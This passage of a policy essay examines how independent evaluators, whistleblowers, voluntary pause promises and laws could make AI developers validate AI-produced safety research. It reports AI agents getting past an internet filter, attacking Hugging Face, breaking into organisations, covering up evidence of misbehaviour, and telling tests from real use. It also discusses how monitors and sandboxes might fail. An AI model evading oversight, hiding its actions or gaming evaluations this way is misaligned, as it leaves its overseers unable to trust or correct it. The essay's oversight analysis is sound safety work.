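4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding continues even if a company dislikes the results.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

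Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from more demand for evaluations, but others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious interest of that kind.

The third condition also limits redactions. The company would have to finish them within a fixed time and could make them only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These limits are stricter than those in November, when Anthropic could redact anything nonpublic. Yet Anthropic could have defended its redactions as protecting intellectual property and public safety, so the letter's terms might not have preserved much of METR's evidence. Their effect depends heavily on who decides whether an interest is critical, which the letter does not specify.

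The letter covers the relationship between evaluators and companies. Apollo Research's design, published on 30 September, covers how evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Evaluation needs both. Evaluators with excellent access might spend months collecting impressions that nobody can act on if they have no definite question to answer. Even if they have one and prove a claim false, their contract might let the developer hide the result.

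Apollo's approach suits a validation condition well, because the condition is already about specific claims. But a developer that selects the claims can leave out the doubtful ones. The invented developer could ask evaluators to test its sandbox and never mention the monitor. Evaluators should therefore be able to add their own claims, starting with one about the decision itself.

### "This decision relied on no unvalidated AI-produced result"

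Each time it approved a training run, a developer that had adopted a validation condition would be claiming that it was not relying on unvalidated AI-produced safety research. One counterexample would disprove this claim, but no amount of searching could completely prove it. Evaluators would therefore need to decide beforehand what to search and what would count as a counterexample.

| What evaluators examine | What would count against the claim |
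|---|---|
| All drafts of the safety case | An estimate improves after an AI-produced result arrives, with no other new evidence |
| Logs of the AI systems' work | Evidence with a person's name on it came from a model |
| Validators' reports and test material | A validator only reran the developer's own test |
| Messages and minutes from before the decision | A leader cites an AI-produced result that the safety case omits |
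| The approval meeting | The discussion turns on such a result |
| Separate interviews with leaders and staff | Someone would have opposed the run without the result |
| Chip orders, budgets and release plans | The company committed itself before validation was finished |

The five-step record could not reveal that A's 95% result had led staff to lower, from 25% to 10%, their estimate of the chance that B would attempt serious harm, but the drafts and interviews could. An embedded evaluator who compared the drafts would see that the estimate had dropped the day after A's report, though the evidence listed for it had not changed. She could then ask the person who changed it why. If the monitor was the reason, the developer would have to validate the monitor or restore the 25% estimate. At 25%, with 15% of attempts escaping the sandbox, the risk would be 3.75%, above the 2% limit.

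An outside evaluator who wants to know why staff changed a number has to ask soon, before they forget the reason. The main advantage of embedding evaluators in a developer, rather than sending them in for an annual review, is that they can ask in time.

Evaluators may need more access than an employee has. The letter's standard is the access of senior staff who assess risks, but those staff may not attend the meeting where the leaders decide. To check a claim about reliance, evaluators would need to attend that meeting or have a recording of it. The leaders could get around this by deciding privately beforehand. To make that harder, each leader could sign a short statement listing every result that influenced the decision. A leader who wanted to hide having relied on the monitor would then have to omit it knowingly, and evaluators could compare the statement with the messages.

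How much a clean result is worth depends on how much the evaluators saw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five developers' claims of this kind is false, and that evaluators with full access discover 70% of the false ones. If they find nothing, the chance that the claim is false falls from 20% to about 7%:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

If there is a 20% chance that a developer's claim to have waited for validation is false, evaluators who see only the finished safety case might not lower it much. They might catch 20% of false claims, in which case finding no problems would lower the chance only to about 17%. Evaluators with more access could publish the same sentence, "we found no evidence of unvalidated reliance", so the report has to list what the evaluators examined and what they asked for but did not get.

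### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A developer would prefer evaluators who rarely find problems. The most obvious way to influence evaluators is to pay them, and METR avoids most such payment. It is funded by donations and accepts no pay for assessing risks, although its *Featured Research* page discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably manage without that help.

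An outside evaluator can't do this work without access, so a company can punish one by inviting someone else next time. Anthropic has not done so yet. It gave METR 11 weeks of data only three months after METR had criticized its February report. That is encouraging, but neither side has faced the hardest case, in which an evaluator's finding would hold back a model worth billions of dollars.

Embedding several organisations, as the letter recommends, would make it harder to replace one critic quietly. Not letting the developer's executives choose the evaluators would be better still. A board committee could choose them, or a regulator could assign them from a list, and the developer could object only to a conflict of interest.

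### Too few people and immature methods

Checking what a decision relied on would probably take much less work than validating the claims. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring system took two people three weeks. If a check on reliance also took six person-weeks, six embedded evaluators working 45 weeks a year could do 45 checks a year if they did nothing else. At Apollo's rate of six person-months per claim, the same team could validate only about ten claims a year. Embedded evaluators should therefore spend most of their time checking that validation happened and was independent, and leave most of the validation to other teams.

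Those teams will have to use methods that are still unreliable. In a November 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, researchers examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that behaves well in a validator's alignment test may therefore be reacting to the test, so a false claim such as "B does not try to deceive people" could pass validation.

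Evaluators can determine who wrote A's 200 transcripts without facing this problem, because they can check records instead of testing a model's behaviour. But the records need protection. In October METR warned that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. If A could edit its own log, an evaluator might search it thoroughly and still not find out who wrote the transcripts.

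Evaluators can at least publish the gaps in the evidence for claims that nobody can settle yet. METR did this in September for a monitor of its own, which blocks dangerous actions by AI agents during tests. METR listed the claims that would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each one and what was still missing.

Evaluators also use AI, as in the November study, where AI agents did the exploring. The developer's own model is convenient for searching millions of log entries because it is already on the developer's machines, but when it searches its own logs for mistakes, it may miss the habits that caused them. A rival company's model might detect more, but using it could send confidential logs to a competitor. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to run a model with public weights on the developer's machines.

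Evaluators could also measure how well the AI search works. Suppose they secretly add 50 fake entries to a copy of the log, each showing a model writing evidence that a person later signed. If the search finds 45 of them, its detection rate for such entries is about 90%, and probably between 79% and 96%. The fake entries have to resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody knows what real ones look like. Evaluators should also state which of their own findings AI produced, and have a person check any finding that clears a decision.

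### Employees who report a broken promise

Employees are the second channel, and they may know things that evaluators don't think to ask about. An engineer may remember that A wrote the transcripts even though the file has her manager's name on it, or she may have heard a leader call validation a formality. A validation condition would make employees' reports easier to write and to check. To show that the developer broke the condition, an employee would need only the dates when B's training began and when the outside team reported, and wouldn't have to argue about how much risk the developer was taking.

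Embedded evaluators could also make reporting safer. An employee who takes internal documents to a journalist may break a confidentiality agreement and expose real secrets. She could instead tell an evaluator who already has access to the documents, without taking anything outside the company. The evaluator can look for the evidence without naming her, and can drop the matter if the logs contradict her. This works only if the evaluator may talk to staff privately and report to the board without the executives' approval. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter requires both. The employee would also need protection against dismissal, since the executives may guess who talked.

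Employees have reasons to keep quiet. Those who own shares in their company lose money if what they report delays its next model. METR published its November report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what KSL reported could be the largest such sale ever. Employees may also like their colleagues, or believe that a less careful competitor would benefit from a delay.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If only four people know, it is about 19%. These figures are only a rough guide because real employees influence each other, but having few potential witnesses will become a bigger problem as AI does more of the research. A human team that faked or misjudged a test would include several potential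 witnesses, but when an AI designs the test, writes the transcripts and reports the result, there may be no employee who knows enough to report anything.

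## How voluntary promises to pause have fared

Evaluators and employees can expose a developer that breaks a validation condition, but a developer that finds the condition too burdensome can avoid breaking it by openly rewriting it. Validation conditions have no track record yet, so the closest evidence is what happened to older promises to pause when safeguards are inadequate.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

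Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 after developing it with METR. The company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not competitors also stopped.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, mention a case from May 2025 in which Anthropic's safety policy worked. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, so it launched the model with stronger protection for its weights and stronger defences against jailbreaks. These safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to hold the model back, and its promise to do so when safeguards are not ready remained untested.

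Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force at the time, also had an exception. If competitors developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would add little to the danger (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, went much further by dropping the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

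Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. A company that pauses alone loses ground while its competitors keep building systems that may be just as dangerous. This may well be right, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The difference seems to be that Anthropic would now lose more by pausing.

The policy director of METR, which helped to develop the original policy, called the revision further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Zhang and colleagues report that he was worried about a "frog-boiling effect". Without a fixed threshold that a model has either crossed or not, the danger can grow in steps that each seem too small to justify stopping.

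The new condition also leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a few months is not a "significant" lead, the condition for a delay may rarely be met.

Anthropic held back a model in the year it changed the policy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company, cites an October statement in which Amodei said Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release between February and June. He thought the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. But by March, Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview and reporting large gains in productivity. Anthropic lost sales and some of its public lead because of the delay, but the model still sped up the company's research. A validation condition would also restrict internal use, since that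 is a scaling decision too.

Two later promises were weaker than the one from 2023. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge the company would never have to keep. In November, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Amodei's if-then commitment has no test, no deadline and no one outside the company to decide whether its condition has been met.

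### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

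These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's current position. The most useful condition is that OpenAI must announce an adjustment, so outsiders would at least know about it, but OpenAI would still judge the overall risk itself.

The clause appears to have lasted at least until September 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published that month, collects every public version of the major safety frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, and the latest OpenAI version in it is the one from 2025. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last much longer.

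If a validation condition had the same exception, OpenAI could relax it after a rival relied on unchecked AI-produced research to release a dangerous model. The four conditions would still require OpenAI to do more checking than the rival, but if the rival did none, a quick review might meet that requirement.

### The commitments made in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers made a promise that was stricter on paper than any of the commitments described above. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, and to publish the frameworks that would set those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed the agreement.

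Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work, yet Zhang and colleagues count eight signatories, or 40%, that never published one. None of the three Chinese signatories did. Stelling and colleagues name six of the companies that had not, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, then scored the frameworks of the other 12 from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

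One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of halting development if its safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul not to build systems they could not make safe, only these four had a written policy that scored as high as 50% on this criterion.

These four policies have weaknesses in their wording. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" when a model reaches a critical capability threshold, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise covered only models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so it might not apply if a rival had already released something equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Giving this the same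 score as OpenAI's firmer promise seems generous, especially since the scoring method is supposed to mark down words like "may".

The ratings cover only what companies wrote, so a low score does not prove that a company would behave badly. Companies can do more or less than they promise. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (similar to a system card), although its framework said it would share evaluation results. The ratings also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 50% includes credit for a promise that Anthropic has since dropped.

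Another criterion, committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, matters more for a validation condition, and all 12 companies scored zero on it. Suppose the developer of models A and B promised to wait for validation but kept the right to edit the validator's report. The outside team would find that the monitor catches 59% of deceptive transcripts, but the public might read only that it "performed well on several categories". A commitment to wait for validation therefore also needs a clause protecting the validator's conclusions.

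### Changes that readers would not notice

Zhu tried to measure how often companies quietly weaken their smaller promises, which can draw less criticism than dropping a famous one. He collected the frameworks of 12 companies and compared successive versions for the seven that had published more than one, covering 12 revisions and 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

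Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the revisions, which included 392 material changes. For 252 of them, or 64%, the account did not specify what had changed and in which direction. This is a strict standard, because a company can fail it by writing that "safeguard requirements changed" without explaining how. Under a lenient standard, which counts a change as undisclosed only if the account never mentions that type of commitment, the figure was 118, or 30%.

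Across all 12 revisions, Zhu found 306 changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the strict standard, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not conclude that companies hide bad news on purpose. The people who write the summaries may simply be more interested in what they have added.

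Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made 86 material changes: 26 were additions, four strengthened a commitment, and 56 weakened, removed or relocated one. Anthropic was open about ending its promise to pause and explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. But 58 of the 86 changes were undisclosed under the strict standard, and 27 under the lenient one. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

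Before its 2025 revision, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The revision replaced this promise with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its 12-item list of changes. A developer could weaken a validation condition in the same way, by changing "an independent validator must" to "we may ask an independent validator to".

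Zhu's counts also allow a rough estimate of how long a validation condition might last. The earlier versions in his 12 comparisons contained about 540 commitments, and companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 43%, in the next version. If a validation condition fared like the average commitment and each revision were independent, its chance of getting through two revisions untouched would be

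0.57² ≈ 0.32

This is probably too pessimistic for minor revisions. Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for most of its revisions, and Zhu left those revisions out of the main comparison. He examined one of them separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found only five material changes among 61 commitments. But a developer has a stronger reason to weaken a condition that can delay a major model than to weaken most other commitments.

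The study's own reliance on AI is a weakness. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the repeat checks, and the only human who judged the results was Zhu, who had designed the study. The models agreed well about whether a change was material but less well about whether a company had announced it. On the hardest cases, two of the models fell below the usual minimum level of agreement for even tentative conclusions. They disagreed mainly about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the strict figure of 64% is less certain than the finding that most changes weaken a commitment. Zhu has published the texts and the coding, so another team could validate the results by hand.

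### The commitments to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything independently, agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

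The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The higher one cannot be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 21%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except in one commitment about public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they may have good reasons not to describe their security. Some points were too easy to earn. For example, companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking them. Companies could also score well for things they would have done anyway, so the study cannot show how much the promises changed their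 behaviour.

The eight commitments covered tasks such as testing models, reporting their limits and paying people who find flaws. None required a company to stop or delay anything. If companies could show that they had done only about half of what they promised, they would probably do worse on a promise that could delay their most valuable product. There is some reason for optimism, though, because the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The six include several of the companies that would most need a validation condition.

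Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months later. For a validation condition, such a report could list every scaling decision since the previous report, the essential claims behind each decision, and the date each claim was validated, which would make any gaps in validation easy to see.

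### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed some of their work several times in 2026, and gave something up to do so. Their reasons are better evidence of how a commitment to wait for validation would fare than the pauses and delays themselves.

OpenAI halted some training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

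OpenAI's written commitment to halt development at a critical capability threshold might also have applied that month. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached this level, and two days later it began releasing the model, with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced requests about hacking. In practice, the promise to halt lasted only until OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough. They may have been, but the promise did not give that decision to anyone else.

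A second halt followed on or shortly after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By the end of November, according to Diario TI, it had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as high-risk for self-improvement, so it had presumably resumed testing.

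OpenAI began this pause before writing its guidelines on safety cases for training, which it published on 28 September, only days after announcing the pause.

On the same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Of OpenAI's three decisions, this is the closest to a validation condition, because OpenAI held back a release over a safety test result. But OpenAI ran the test itself and was responding to a bad result, whereas a validation condition would also block a release after a good result that nobody independent had confirmed.

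Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. It kept training models in other ways.

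Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to better protect its models' weights and improve the models' alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, research continues on a smaller scale during the delay, which the company may extend if the security and alignment work has not produced good enough results by January.

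| Decision | Trigger | Length | Who could verify it | Did an earlier written promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts training, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Outsiders studied the attack, but the dates come from OpenAI | Not clearly: its written promise to halt depended on capability |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September | Agent got past an internet filter | Open-ended | Mainly OpenAI | Not clearly, for the same reason |
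| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Indefinite | The public could see that no release followed, but not the tests | Perhaps: its framework has aims for misaligned models but no pass mark |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Announced a month after it disclosed the break-ins | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic | Not clearly |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Precaution | At least six weeks | Mainly Anthropic, though investors had a written statement | No: Amodei calls it voluntary |

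Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the pretraining delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day training starts. The main point is fair, since the public can't tell a six-week delay from a schedule that slipped for other reasons, but the claim is a little too strong. The same post mentions that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Embedded evaluators might also be able to check the dates, if Anthropic shows them the plans.

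The delay has also not yet affected Anthropic's products. The company released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. The delay may still push back the release of its next model by six weeks.

### Waiting when nothing has gone wrong

In four of the five cases, a company stopped after something had visibly gone wrong. In the hypothetical case, by contrast, the developer's leaders have a report that the monitor catches 95% of deceptive behaviour. There has been no break-in or failed test, and the only reason to wait is that nobody independent has checked the finding. OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour after incidents is therefore weak evidence of whether they would wait in this situation.

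Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the one precedent for stopping without an incident, and its length is encouraging. A developer that can wait six weeks could probably also wait the eight weeks validators would need to check model B's 40 essential claims at the rate assumed earlier. It is less clear that a developer would accept the four months that Apollo Research's team has for just four difficult claims.

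But Anthropic chose when its delay would start, what it would achieve and when the work would be good enough. Under a validation condition, an outside team would decide when the work was good enough. Companies have found it hard to give up this kind of control even when they have promised to. Two months after Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators with employee-like access, thezvi judged that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies let evaluators in but, without having to reword their commitments, restricted what the evaluators could see to protect their intellectual property.

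Amodei offers a reason to expect more from voluntary promises. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practice. If safety researchers preferred to work where someone checks AI-produced evidence, a developer with a validation condition would find it easier to hire them. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Amodei is also the person who benefits most from this account, and he gives no figures. This pressure did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

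A developer could make a validation condition harder to drop when meeting it becomes burdensome. The most useful addition would be a notice period, such as a rule that any weakening takes effect only after six months and never applies to a model already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have changed its mind about pausing, but not in order to release a particular model. The developer should also publish a redline of every revision and list each material change, noting whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, as Zhu recommends. A developer could still delete the notice period itself, unless the period also applied to its own removal.

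Even with these additions, only the developer could enforce the promise. The evidence so far suggests that a voluntary validation condition would probably work for claims that outsiders can check in a few weeks, and for companies that already disclose a lot. It would be least dependable when validation was taking months, a rival was about to release a stronger model, and the developer's own results looked good.

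## Laws and contracts that could make the wait binding

A law could stop a developer from dropping a validation condition when it becomes inconvenient. No law or bill described below requires developers to validate AI-produced safety claims before relying on them, but several contain provisions that could be used in such a requirement. These laws and bills differ in what triggers them and in whether they let anyone stop a scaling decision.

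### European rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, which would stop a release there but not a training run outside the EU, such as in California.

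A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties, and its safety chapter comes closer than the act to requiring validation. Developers that sign it promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Normally they must also have independent evaluators test the model. But developers judge the risks themselves, and the evaluators test the model rather than the research behind the safety case. They could test model B thoroughly before its release without asking who wrote the 200 transcripts that A used to test its monitor.

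The EU's incident-reporting rule shows how an unclear definition can weaken a legal duty. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two 2026 incidents, one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. A legal validation condition would have the same problem if it left "essential" or "AI-produced" undefined.

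### Enforcing a developer's own framework

California could enforce a validation condition under an existing law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. SB 53 lists the topics the framework must cover, including catastrophic risk from models the developer uses internally, but leaves most of the content to the developer.

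For the invented developer, this could work as follows:

1. The developer adds the draft validation clause to the framework it publishes under SB 53.
2. The law now obliges it to wait until someone independent has validated its AI-produced essential claims.
3. Its leaders approve B's training while the outside team is still testing the monitor.
4. A member of the safety team tells the state's attorney general, and SB 53 protects her from retaliation.
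5. The attorney general sues, and the court can impose a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

The $1 million fine is tiny for a leading developer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, so the fine is less than a millionth of that. The fine also comes after the decision, and the developer might finish training B before a court rules. The threat of a lawsuit would deter developers mostly through embarrassment and the loss of customers who avoid companies that break the law.

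The developer can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the change and a justification. It might therefore delete the clause, approve B the next day and publish the justification weeks later, though a court might hold it to the published version until then. A notice period, like the six months suggested earlier, would help. If the developer wrote that period into the same framework, and required the same notice before removing it, the law would oblige the developer to comply.

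New York's RAISE Act has larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Anthropic supported all three as transparency laws. They also require developers to report serious incidents. By June, Anthropic had concluded that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed the power to block dangerous models.

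### A compliance document beside the voluntary policy

SB 53 would make a validation condition binding only if the developer put it in the framework it writes for that law. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". If Anthropic put a validation condition only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the duty to comply with the SB 53 framework would not cover it.

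A more charitable explanation for having two documents is that a company will make fewer and vaguer promises if it can be fined for missing any it publishes. Keeping the legal document separate lets the company publish more ambitious aims elsewhere, which may be better than not publishing them. But a validation condition is supposed to hold even when the developer would rather ignore it, so it belongs in the document that the state can enforce.

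SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which offers some protection even if the condition is in the other document. Anthropic might break this rule if it claimed to have waited for validation when it had not, but it could comply by saying nothing about its decision.

A legislature could close the gap by writing the validation condition into law, so that every large developer has the same duty and none can amend it. This would be better than treating every published safety commitment as part of the legal framework, which would discourage developers from publishing commitments.

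### Amodei's other principles

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would go further than the state laws by letting the government stop a training run. Hot Air, though hostile to the plan, summarizes its provisions in detail. Apart from the 60 to 90 day wait and a requirement to host embedded evaluators, they are:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but would not have to publish all of it.
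- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test for risks such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release, after following a defined administrative process.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each. It could block models that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if they posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models.

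In June, Anthropic had proposed a power to block only a model's deployment. The extension to training and internal use matters because AI-produced safety research can influence a decision long before the public hears about a new model.

A new model and its capabilities trigger these principles, so a validation condition would have to be added. The risk assessment could list the essential claims and name who validated each one, and the agency could refuse to count an AI-produced claim that nobody had validated. This might also help with an objection from thezvi, who likes the idea of mandatory risk reports but does not know how to specify one that a company could not game. A list of claims, each with a test that somebody outside the company ran, is harder to game than a general account of the risks, though a company could still leave a claim out.

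Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason to doubt that it will fight for the plan. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That contradicts the pacing principle, which specifically covers models that are not an imminent danger. Amodei has since written that passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation anyway, and suggests that somebody test this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

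### Bills before Congress

The most restrictive federal bill, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

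The new agency could make validation part of its model reviews. But no amount of validated evidence would be enough for a system that met the definition of superintelligence. The bill's supporters would probably see this as an advantage, since they doubt anyone can show that such a system is safe.

Fist and Khan's group at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes the opposite approach and looks for measures that would be useful even if automated AI research is not dangerous. The group wants measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, cost little, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, do not disadvantage careful developers or countries, and create no new regulator that someone is likely to misuse. They are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. If slowing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation and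 give companies that cross them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI.

Their 23 recommendations include laws on reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and disclosing how companies manage the risks of automated research. They oppose a law forcing companies to publish the underlying science. Two bills already contain some of what they recommend. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up AI research.

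These reporting duties would not stop a scaling decision. But Congress could require the confidential summary to list essential claims, who produced each and whether anyone had validated it. This would add little burden, reveal few secrets and let the government see how often developers rely on unchecked AI research. It seems a sensible first step, because nobody outside the companies knows whether such reliance is common.

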